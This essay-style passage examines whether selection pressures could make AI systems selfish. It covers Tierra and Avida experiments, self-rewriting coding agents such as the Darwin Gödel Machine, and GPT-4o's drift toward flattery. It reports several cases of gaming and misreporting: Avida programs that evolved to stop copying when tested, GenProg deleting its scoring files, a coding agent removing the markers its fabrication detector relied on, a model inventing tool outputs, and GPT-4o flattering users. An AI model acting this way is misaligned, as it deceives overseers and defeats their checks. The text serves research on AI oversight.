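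A singleton may not be the only way to end competitive pressure. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a community survive even if its neighbours were more competitive.

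If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, then it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30% chance, strong coordination a 40% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 20% chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. These percentages are made up, but the result comes close to zero only with considerable confidence in at least one of the three.

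## Self-copying programs in artificial-life experiments

Hendrycks and his critics both expect selfishness to evolve in an ecosystem setting, where programs copy themselves and nobody chooses among them. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems, have created such conditions since the early 1990s. Their programs are tiny, so the researchers can watch thousands of generations and trace a change back to a single copying error.

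### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) introduced a simulated computer called Tierra. Thomas Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. He put it in an empty memory with room for about 60,000 instructions and gave it no task or score.

The program first finds its own beginning and end, which are marked by short patterns, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then obtains a free block of memory of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy, which starts running independently. Making the first copy takes 839 processor steps, and each later copy takes 813. Tierra gives every program a short turn on the processor and then starts again with the first. Programs can read and run the code in each other's blocks but cannot overwrite it.

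After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs and their unfinished copies fill 80% of memory. A routine that Ray named the reaper then begins deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when one of its instructions fails. The reaper therefore deletes badly flawed programs early and usually deletes the rest when they are old.

Ray deliberately made the copying unreliable. Tierra flipped a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of an 80-instruction program contained an error. It also flipped bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate.

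Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that one such error was enough to produce a parasite. In the original program, the marker at the start of the copying code differs by a single symbol from the one at the program's end. If an error turns the copying marker into the end marker, the program stops measuring itself too early and calculates its length as 45 instructions. It then copies only its first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying code. The resulting short program can't reproduce alone. But when it calls for copying code, Tierra searches the surrounding memory for the right marker, and if a neighbour has one within a few hundred instructions, the short program runs the neighbour's code instead.

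Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run. They did not damage their hosts directly, but they copied faster and competed for the same memory. They couldn't take over completely, because when hosts became rare, most parasites had no copying code within reach and their calls to it failed. These failures moved them up the reaper's queue toward deletion, and the hosts recovered.

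Some hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant programs of 79 instructions, it reproduced a little and then died out. Later, a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could live off the resistant hosts. Other hosts exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the copying code of one 80-instruction program, that code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the host's, so the parasite's processor then made copies of the host. Programs of this kind drove the parasites to extinction.

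The survivors were close relatives, and programs of 61 instructions evolved among them that could reproduce only beside similar programs. This fits Hamilton's rule about help between relatives. But 27-instruction cheats soon invaded these groups by capturing processors that were passing between neighbours. The whole sequence took about a billion steps.

Tierra therefore supports the claim about selfishness in an ecosystem. Ray wrote no parasites or cheats, and the programs had no goals. In a much longer run, one program acquired a way to double its share of processor time, a simple case of gaining resources without reasoning about their use.

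However, the results depended heavily on the rules Ray chose. He studied the parasites in detail only when every program got an equal turn on the processor, which favours short programs. When he made turns proportional to length, so that size gave no advantage, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. When he favoured long programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. Someone who controls the environment can influence what evolves without choosing individual programs, much as Bostrom proposed to do with taxes.

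### Programs that stopped copying when tested

Unlike Ray, who let his programs evolve freely, Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, tried to prevent one kind of change and failed twice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand stories, includes his account.

Ofria worked with Avida, a later system of the same kind, which he had helped develop. Avida's programs receive numbers as input, and programs that perform certain logical operations on these numbers get more processor time and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how populations cope with high mutation rates, but faster copying was interfering with the experiment. He therefore had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it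 was faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs now stopped copying when they received them. This made them look slower than their parents, or even dead, in the test, although they copied faster than ever in the main population.

This could happen without any program understanding the test. A program's behaviour can depend on the numbers it reads, and random mutations change that dependence in many ways. Suppose 10,000 mutants copy 10% faster than their parents in the main population, and one of them happens to stop copying when it reads the test's numbers. The system deletes the other 9,999 and keeps that one. In a population of 1,000, its descendants would make up half the total after about 73 generations, unless bad luck wiped them out early.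 The test removed every fast mutant except those that looked slow, which led to a result that a person would reach by planning.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because programs evolved to perform the rewarded operations only some of the time. A program that performs an operation half the time has a 50% chance of passing. Ofria also tested programs only when they mutated, so once a program had passed by luck, its exact copies were not tested. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed down each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

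The episode is relevant to Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness. Ofria's programs began with neither faster copying nor the behaviour that concealed it. Both came from random mutations, and his attempt to remove the faster copying made programs with both traits common. Faster copying also gave the programs an advantage outside the test, as the argument from deception requires.

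Ofria's third attempt succeeded, which makes the experiment less discouraging about human control than it first looks. But he could measure every program in the place where it actually ran, which is much harder for a company whose models run on other people's computers. The experiment is also one of 32 stories that Lehman and colleagues selected from 90 submissions because they were surprising. It shows that selection can produce such behaviour, but not that it often does.

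Evolving programs for a specific purpose can also go wrong. The same collection describes GenProg, a system that evolved repairs for faulty software. It scored each candidate repair by how closely the output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring routine then gave perfect scores to every candidate.

### Neural networks that copy their own description

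In Tierra and Avida, the system introduces most of the errors, at a rate the experimenter chooses. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, wanted errors that came from the copier itself. They used small neural networks, which belong to the same broad family as today's large AI models. Each generation went as follows:

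1. Every network starts as a string of 100 bits. A separate network, which never changes, translates the string into computer code that specifies the new network's layers and training settings.
2. Standard software trains the new network on two tasks at once, recognizing handwritten digits and reproducing whatever 100-bit string it receives.
3. The trained network classifies 3,000 new images and copies its own string many times. Networks that classify better have more offspring on average, and the offspring get the copied strings, errors included.
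4. The software discards any offspring whose string translates into code that doesn't run.

The main experiment had 1,000 networks and lasted 6,000 generations. Each generation took an average of 17.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, or about 73 days in total.

Average fitness rose, and 24 mutations spread through essentially the whole population. Sixteen of them changed the networks' code. The other eight did not, and probably spread because they happened to be in successful strings.

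The accuracy of copying could evolve because networks inherited a setting that divided their training between copying and the digit task. In the first networks, too much of the training went to digits, and they made between 2 and 7 errors per copy. By the last 500 generations, the average was one error in 25 copies. Shvartzman and Ram did not reward accurate copying directly, but networks that copied badly left more offspring that didn't run.

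A mutant in generation 805 illustrates the trade-off between recognizing digits and copying accurately. It moved one layer of the network from copying to digit recognition, which raised recognition accuracy from 93% to 96% but also raised copying errors from under 0.02 per copy to 5.5. Only about 6% of its offspring could run. One offspring survived with six new mutations, which together undid the change, and three of the six later spread through the population.

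These networks did not replicate autonomously. The researchers chose the digit task and trained the networks to copy, and their software built each new generation. The networks also did not inherit weights, so each one had to learn to read digits from scratch, unlike a copy of an AI model.

### Too few errors and too many

If copying is perfect, selection can only act on the variants that already exist, and evolution stops once one kind has replaced the others. With too many copying errors, though, offspring lose whatever made their parents successful.

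Ray compared eight mutation rates in Tierra. The population often died out at the two highest rates, at which mutations hit every program or every second program in each generation. Programs improved in efficiency fastest when mutations hit one in four per generation. Below that rate, evolution slowed as mutations became rarer.

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out a limit of this kind, called the error threshold. *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* is about the origin of life, when molecules had to copy themselves without the machinery that modern cells use to correct mistakes. The limit follows from a short calculation.

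Take a sequence of $N$ symbols, and let $q$ be the probability of copying each symbol correctly. The whole copy is then correct with probability $q^N$. Suppose the best sequence reproduces $\sigma$ times as fast as all the others, and errors in the others never recreate it. For every copy that a rival makes, the best sequence makes $\sigma$ copies, of which $\sigma q^N$ are correct on average. It can persist only if this number is greater than 1, so the greatest length that selection can maintain is

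$$N_{\max} = \frac{\ln \sigma}{-\ln q} \approx \frac{\ln \sigma}{1-q}$$

If the best sequence copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals, with 99% accuracy per symbol, it can persist only up to a length of 229 symbols. At 300 symbols, only 4.9% of its copies would be correct, so it would leave 0.49 correct copies for every copy a rival made and would disappear. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% raises the limit to about 2,300 symbols. For a sequence of $N$ symbols with accuracy $q$ per symbol and a speed advantage of $\sigma$, the average number of errors per copy, $N(1-q)$, must stay below about $\ln \sigma$, which is 2.3 in this example.

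Some errors do no harm, which raises the limit. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, allow for this by replacing $q$ with $q + (1-q)\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of single errors that make no difference. If 40% are harmless, the limit in the example rises from 229 to 382 symbols. They tested the formula on a simulated population of about 10,000 RNA molecules, each 76 symbols long. The formula predicted that the fittest type would disappear at an error rate of 5% per symbol, and in the simulation it disappeared between 4.5% and 4.8%.

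A population that crosses the threshold may survive but lose its fittest type to types that copy more slowly and are less damaged by errors, as Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) point out in *Quasispecies Made Simple*. It goes extinct only when no type can replace itself. The formula is also less general than it looks, because the threshold's position, and even its existence, depends on how fitness varies between sequences, as Wilke (2005) notes in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*. Most of the literature assumes a single best sequence and no fatal mutations.

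The weights of an AI model are far from this limit, because computers almost always copy files exactly. Software commonly checks a copy by computing a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file. If the copy's checksum differs from the original's, the software can copy the file again. A million copies of a model are therefore normally identical. An AI system that copied itself with ordinary tools would get the same accuracy, so random copying errors would produce almost no variation for selection to act on.

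This is an obstacle to the kind of evolution seen in Tierra, but not to evolution through deliberate changes, such as a coding agent rewriting its own scaffold. Exact copying then helps selection, because every later copy keeps a successful change intact, however large the file is.

### From 80 instructions to a large model

Ray and the neural-network researchers both had to design their systems so that random errors could be useful. According to Ray, a random change to an ordinary computer program is almost certain to break it. He therefore gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions, in which programs find code by matching patterns rather than by exact address. Shvartzman and Ram trained their translating network on a million examples of code, and added noise during training so that small changes to a string would usually have little or no effect.

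A large model's weights are probably less fragile than ordinary code, since a slight change to one number among billions rarely matters much. But tolerating random errors doesn't make the model better. Training adjusts all the weights together in a direction that improves the score, and random errors seem unlikely to improve it as effectively.

Tierra's programs were also far smaller than large AI models. The original program was only 400 bits long, and the larger computers Ray used ran about a million steps a minute, enough to copy it some 1,200 times. A large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive hardware to run, so its populations will be smaller and its generations longer. The prompts and memory files in an agent's scaffold are much closer in size to Tierra's programs, and changing a few words seldom makes them useless. If anything like Tierra's parasites appears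 among AI agents, it will more likely consist of text that agents pass to one another than of mutated weights. This is conjecture, but Tierra offers some support for it. Once parasites were common, they moved pieces of code between programs, and evolution could continue even with the deliberate errors switched off.

Tierra gives little reason to expect that self-copying alone would make programs more intelligent. When Ray favoured short programs, different runs got stuck at 22, 27 or 30 instructions. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the original program, but copying was still all it did. This is evidence against the idea that selection among copies would make AI models capable. It doesn't limit what large models could do, because they are already capable before any such selection begins.

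Ofria's result is the most likely to carry over to AI development, because it does not depend on the size of the programs or the source of the mutations. It requires many variants, a test that differs from normal use in some way that affects behaviour, and an advantage for variants that behave differently outside the test. AI development differs most in the number of variants. Ofria's system tested every new mutant, so even very unlikely ways of passing had many chances to turn up. They have far fewer chances at a company that tests a few dozen candidate models a year, although the company would lose some of that protection if it let agents generate and test thousands of variants automatically.

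## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and keep what works

Random copying errors rarely improve a large AI model, so most useful variation in AI has to come from deliberate changes. Since 2025 researchers have built coding agents that make such changes to themselves and pass them on to later versions. The agents usually leave the model's weights unchanged and rewrite the scaffold around it, which many papers call a harness. As *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out, this avoids the cost of retraining and works even if a company keeps the model's weights secret.

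### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Goedel Machines* (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite would help. In practice, hardly any change to a complex AI system comes with such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one simple agent, made of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. It then repeats these steps:

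1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement to the agent's code.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children face a longer test.
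5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solved and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved 20% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.047. One that solved 50% gets 0.5, so the system is about ten times as likely to pick it. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are nearly level. Agents never leave the archive, so beyond the basic check in step 5, all the selection happens in the choice of parents.

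The team ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
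| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, because it lets the system go back to an older agent after a bad change that would otherwise handicap every later agent. It also lets the system keep developing a line of agents that looks unpromising for a while. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

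Self-modification also helped. When the starting agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving agents. The evidence for this is weaker because the SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A run without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference there.

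The Polyglot scores in the table are somewhat inflated because they come from the 50 tasks the system used to choose among agents. On the whole benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks and the starting agent solved 14.2%.

The agents improved through ordinary engineering. They learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some of these gains carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But on Polyglot, where the search had used a different model, the evolved agent beat the starting one by little more than one percentage point when switched to either Claude model.

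### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in Claude. When its input became very long, Claude sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running the tool. To detect this, the scaffold added special markers to its records whenever an agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating tool use. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitation and using real tools throughout.

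Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the code that added the markers the detector looked for, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer catch them.

This is a small but real example of step 5 of the argument, in which the traits that help a variant spread are not the ones people want. Only one agent in one experiment cheated this way, and the researchers caught it. In the main coding experiments, they inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no agent that had memorized the answers to private tests. But a system that used the score alone would have ranked the cheating agent best. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was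 more common when the code wasn't hidden.

The cheating here took only two edits, whereas Ofria's programs needed a great many random mutations to find a way past his test. A language model's proposals are not random, and many of them concern whatever affects the score. A company that tests only a few dozen variants is therefore less safe from this kind of cheating than one would expect from the artificial-life experiments.

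### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later systems changed how parents are chosen and what their children can learn from. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, judges an agent by the results of all its descendants. An agent that scores 40% and produces good successors can therefore be chosen as a parent over one that scores 45% and produces poor ones. Harris's model of self-designing programs predicts that a program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do.

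*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which lineages learn from one another. The system picks two parent agents at a time, and each receives both agents' code changes, task records and results before editing itself. With newer Claude models, the system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7% with the same models and about the same number of agents. The best human-designed agent with public code and confirmed results scored 71.8%.

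The highest scores so far are on Polyglot. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. With the same scaffold, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 96.9%. Much of the progress since 2025 comes from better models, but the Qwen gain came from the scaffold alone.

Some agents can also change the procedure they use to improve themselves. In the original system, people wrote the instructions that told o1 how to look for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made those instructions part of the agent's editable code. The new system gained about as much on Polyglot as the original, and it also worked outside coding. Its agents learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and test accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, though the starting agent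 scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Agents also built themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance, and what they had learned about improving agents still helped in an unrelated task, grading mathematics solutions. Zhang and colleagues say this does not yet show that self-improvement speeds itself up.

### What people still control

People chose the benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine, wrote the rule for picking parents and decided what the archive would keep. The agents could not edit any of this. They ran in isolated environments with time limits. They did not replicate autonomously, because the surrounding program decided when to make a child and from which parent. This is domestication in the sense used in Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks.

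This is an unusual kind of domestication, though. A dog breeder sees each litter, whereas the researchers set a rule and a test and could then leave the system alone for two weeks. Their control depends on how good the test is, as the agent with the perfect score showed.

Some of the rules are becoming editable too. The main *Hyperagents* experiments kept the rule for choosing parents fixed, but the team also ran preliminary experiments in which agents could change it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators evolve along with the agents, so the test changes during a run. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), an account of that project, stresses that the work is preliminary. People still start such a system and can stop it, but they no longer write the exact standard that determines which agents have successors.

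### Designed changes and borrowed parts

Language models design the mutations in these systems. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the use of language models as "intelligent mutation operators" to Evolution through Large Models, a 2023 method. A random change to an ordinary program will almost certainly break it, but 51% of the children in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run could still edit code. The figure was 33% when the starting agent made all the changes. The models' foresight was far from perfect, but it allowed the run to achieve in 80 attempts what random errors might not achieve in billions.

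Boudry and Friederich expect less selfishness from directed variation than from blind evolution. That holds if the designer wants what people want and can foresee the effects of a change. But in these systems the designer is a language model that uses its foresight to raise a score.

Useful parts can also move between lineages. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove the improvement on SWE-bench. The best agent in their system, which shares parts between lineages, had eight of them, while the best agent in the comparison system had five. Other branches of the comparison system had discovered the missing four, but that system could not transfer them between branches. The best agent in the sharing system drew on 17 earlier agents, while the best agent in the comparison system drew on 9.

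The transfer can happen without copying any code. In Liu and colleagues' system, an agent that failed a task can read the record of how an agent from another lineage handled it. It then works out what the other agent did differently and adapts the idea to its own code.

Sharing between agents makes evolution faster but also makes unwanted traits harder to remove. Ofria's remedy of policing each line of descent works less well if agents borrow from one another, because a bad trait may already have spread to other lineages. But sharing also spreads repairs. When Weng and colleagues put bugs into agents, those that could learn from a healthy partner recovered in 1.4 rounds on average, while those that worked alone took 5.

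### Learning on the job

The agents described so far improve between tests. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that improves while the agent is working. They used long video games, mainly Pokémon Red and Emerald. The agent sees the screen and a simple text map of its surroundings, and presses buttons. It starts with no advice about the game.

From time to time, the same model also reviews the recent record of play for problems, such as walking in circles. It then edits four parts of the scaffold: the main instructions, the memory, a library of small programs called skills, and a set of specialized helper agents. The game continues from where it was, so the agent can learn from problems that appear only after many hours.

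With the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, this agent typically reached all 31 of the Emerald milestones studied for $130. The same model without the self-editing scaffold reached 98% of them for $215. The self-editing agent's navigation skills at first found routes almost 50% longer than the best possible ones, but soon found routes within 10% of the best length. The method depends on a capable model, however. The much weaker Gemini Flash-Lite reached 20% of the milestones with the plain scaffold and at most 13% when it edited its own scaffold.

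Agents can pass on what they learn from one run to the next. On Pokémon Red, agents that began a new game with the scaffold from an earlier run, and kept refining it, reached every milestone with fewer button presses than agents that began from nothing. Passing on the scaffold only requires copying a folder. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian, after Darwin's predecessor Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

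How much self-rewriting matters depends on whether an agent saves what it learns. Karten's *Continual Harness: An Efficient Self-Improving Agent on ARC-AGI-3*, a follow-up post, compares two scaffolds around the same Gemini model on 25 puzzle games with hidden rules. With Continual Harness, 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills, and it scored 20.5% at a cost of $774. With the rival scaffold, Hermes, the agent repeatedly wrote useful programs and discarded them, and it scored 8.3% at a cost of $5,674.

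An exact copy of a scaffold can lose its advantage, or even lower performance, when it is used with a different model. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a scaffold that had evolved around Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 68.4 on office-style tasks when researchers attached it to Gemini. The simple scaffold it had evolved from scored 73.9.

### How identical copies can pool what they learn

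Geoffrey Hinton's point about digital copies concerns weights rather than scaffolds. Suppose three identical copies of a model study different data, and each calculates how to change a weight that is currently 0.50. The first copy gets a change of +0.04, the second −0.01 and the third +0.03. The average is +0.02, so all three set the weight to 0.52. If they do this for every weight, each copy learns from all three sets of data after studying only one.

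The benefit grows with the number of copies. If 1,000 copies each study 1,000 documents in a day and then pool their changes, every copy has learned from a million documents. A person reading ten a day would take about 274 years to read that many. People can't pool knowledge this way because no two brains have the same connections. Separately trained models can't easily do it either, because a weight in the same position may serve a different function in each.

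AI companies routinely use this method during training, when they divide the data among many processors and combine the results, but they mostly stop after release. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) describes the usual practice as training a system in advance and then freezing it, even though the world keeps changing and many systems still receive feedback. The millions of copies of a popular model running at any moment do not update one another's weights.

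Deployed agents pool their experience more slowly and loosely. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a scaffold that lets an agent save a fact or a skill for all later sessions without changing its weights. Records of its work can also serve as training data for later models, but this form of pooling involves a long delay and depends on developers. Karten and colleagues came closer to Hinton's idea when they updated the weights of Gemma, a small open-weight model, while it played Pokémon. But this was a single model learning from its own play and a stronger model's corrections, not many copies learning from one another.

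With full pooling, copies would constantly merge what they learn and stay identical, so selection would have no differences among them to act on. Competition would continue between different models and between the companies that own them. Pooling would also spread a bad lesson to every copy at once, whereas a bad lesson in one agent's private memory harms only that agent and its descendants.

### Would an agent stop its own evolution?

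One objection to the whole argument is that a sufficiently capable agent would not let itself evolve. Suppose an agent's only goal is to keep a company's accounts accurate, and it is considering a rewrite that would make it care more about speed. The new version would make more errors, so the agent should reject the rewrite and make only copies that share its goal. Schmidhuber designed his Gödel machine to change its goals only if it can first prove that the change is useful according to its current goals.

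If this is right, selection has much less variation to act on, since the goals of each lineage stay fixed. But the objection covers only goals. The accounting agent has good reason to become faster and cleverer as long as it stays accurate, so its abilities would keep changing. The objection is also not very reassuring, because an agent that protects its goals from its own edits has the same reason to protect them from its developers.

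The strongest reply is that agents don't know themselves well enough. A Gödel machine relies on proofs that real systems can't supply. Today's agents can't identify their goals by inspecting their own weights, and they often misjudge much simpler changes. In an earlier Pokémon project that Karten and colleagues describe, an agent deleted a working tool, replaced it with one it called in the wrong format, and wrote a note in its memory to trust the new tool. It was stuck for 1,003 turns. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats preserving earlier behaviour through later edits as a separate problem, which repeated improvement does not solve.

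Small mistakes add up over many edits. If each edit has a 1% chance of shifting an agent's goals without the agent noticing, the chance of at least one shift is 63% after 100 edits. An agent could avoid this by never editing itself, but even exact copies can start to behave differently as they collect different memories or when a developer replaces the underlying model.

Refusing to change is also a disadvantage if other agents keep improving. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 agents copy themselves exactly, while the other 10 improve so that their fitness advantage is 1% in the first generation, 2% in the second, and so on. The improvers outnumber the exact copiers after 32 generations. With a constant advantage of 1%, it would take them 462 generations.

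This reply from competition is weaker than it looks, because an agent can improve its skills without changing its goals. Agents that preserve their goals fall behind only if those goals are a handicap, as a commitment to obeying the law might be in a market where cheating is profitable. In that case the reply depends on Hendrycks's claim about weak side-constraints. Competition also can't remove a careful agent that has no rivals, or one that can stop its rivals from changing.

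The agents in these experiments do not face this choice. People instruct each parent to modify itself, and if one returned an unchanged copy, the system could still pick another parent from the archive.

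## GPT-4o and selection by users and markets

Companies keep and imitate the versions of commercial chatbots that people like and come back to, whereas the self-rewriting coding agents were selected for their benchmark scores. Competition for users could therefore spread traits that people would reject if they thought about them, or that harm other people. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

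### How GPT-4o became flattering

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times without changing its name. The company's *Model Release Notes* for August 2024 describe an update that users "tend to prefer", although OpenAI couldn't say exactly how the new answers differed.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which went wrong. Engineers made many versions of the model with slightly different recipes. The company kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave these to some of its users. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried it and thought it felt off, because it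 was too eager to praise people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.

HH flattered its users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes in training that together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

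Users' approval therefore influenced the model twice. Their ratings shaped its weights during training, and their behaviour in the trial then helped OpenAI choose among finished versions. Only the second step is selection between variants. Neither step included a test for flattery, nor did the rest of OpenAI's release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Many users complained immediately after the release. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

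The same version pleased people in the trial but annoyed the public, possibly because flattery works best on someone who doesn't know that everyone else is getting it too. People in the trial saw only their own conversations, but after the release users could compare theirs online.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to a late-March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. The company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a trait spreads because it happens to occur together with a useful one.

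### Withdrawal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the company removed the older models from ChatGPT without a notice period. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

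*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Others objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how the average user felt.

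Altman gave in within days. Subscribers could choose GPT-4o again, and usage would determine how long it stayed available, according to Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Adds Custom Personalities, Brings Back GPT-4o After User Backlash*. By 13 August all paying users had access, TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users* reported. In September, however, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system might switch emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked.

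In October Turley told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 was warmer, and GPT-5.2 kept its tone, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*. In December OpenAI added a setting that let users choose how warm ChatGPT should be.

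OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" both newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some business and education customers kept it until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

### Selection or correction?

Several parts of this story fit the argument from selection. OpenAI had many variants, and users' reactions helped determine which one it kept. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users' attachment to it led the company to bring it back for about six months. Hendrycks had predicted that AIs would be harder to switch off if people depended on them for companionship. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's similar warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. None of this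 required GPT-4o to have a goal of staying available or any information about OpenAI's plan to retire it.

The clearest sign of heredity is that GPT-4o's warmth appeared in later models. GPT-5.1 didn't need GPT-4o's weights to be warm, because developers could imitate what users missed. OpenAI tried to keep the warmth without the flattery. It wanted GPT-5 to feel warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal. An update in February 2026 made GPT-5.2's tone more measured again.

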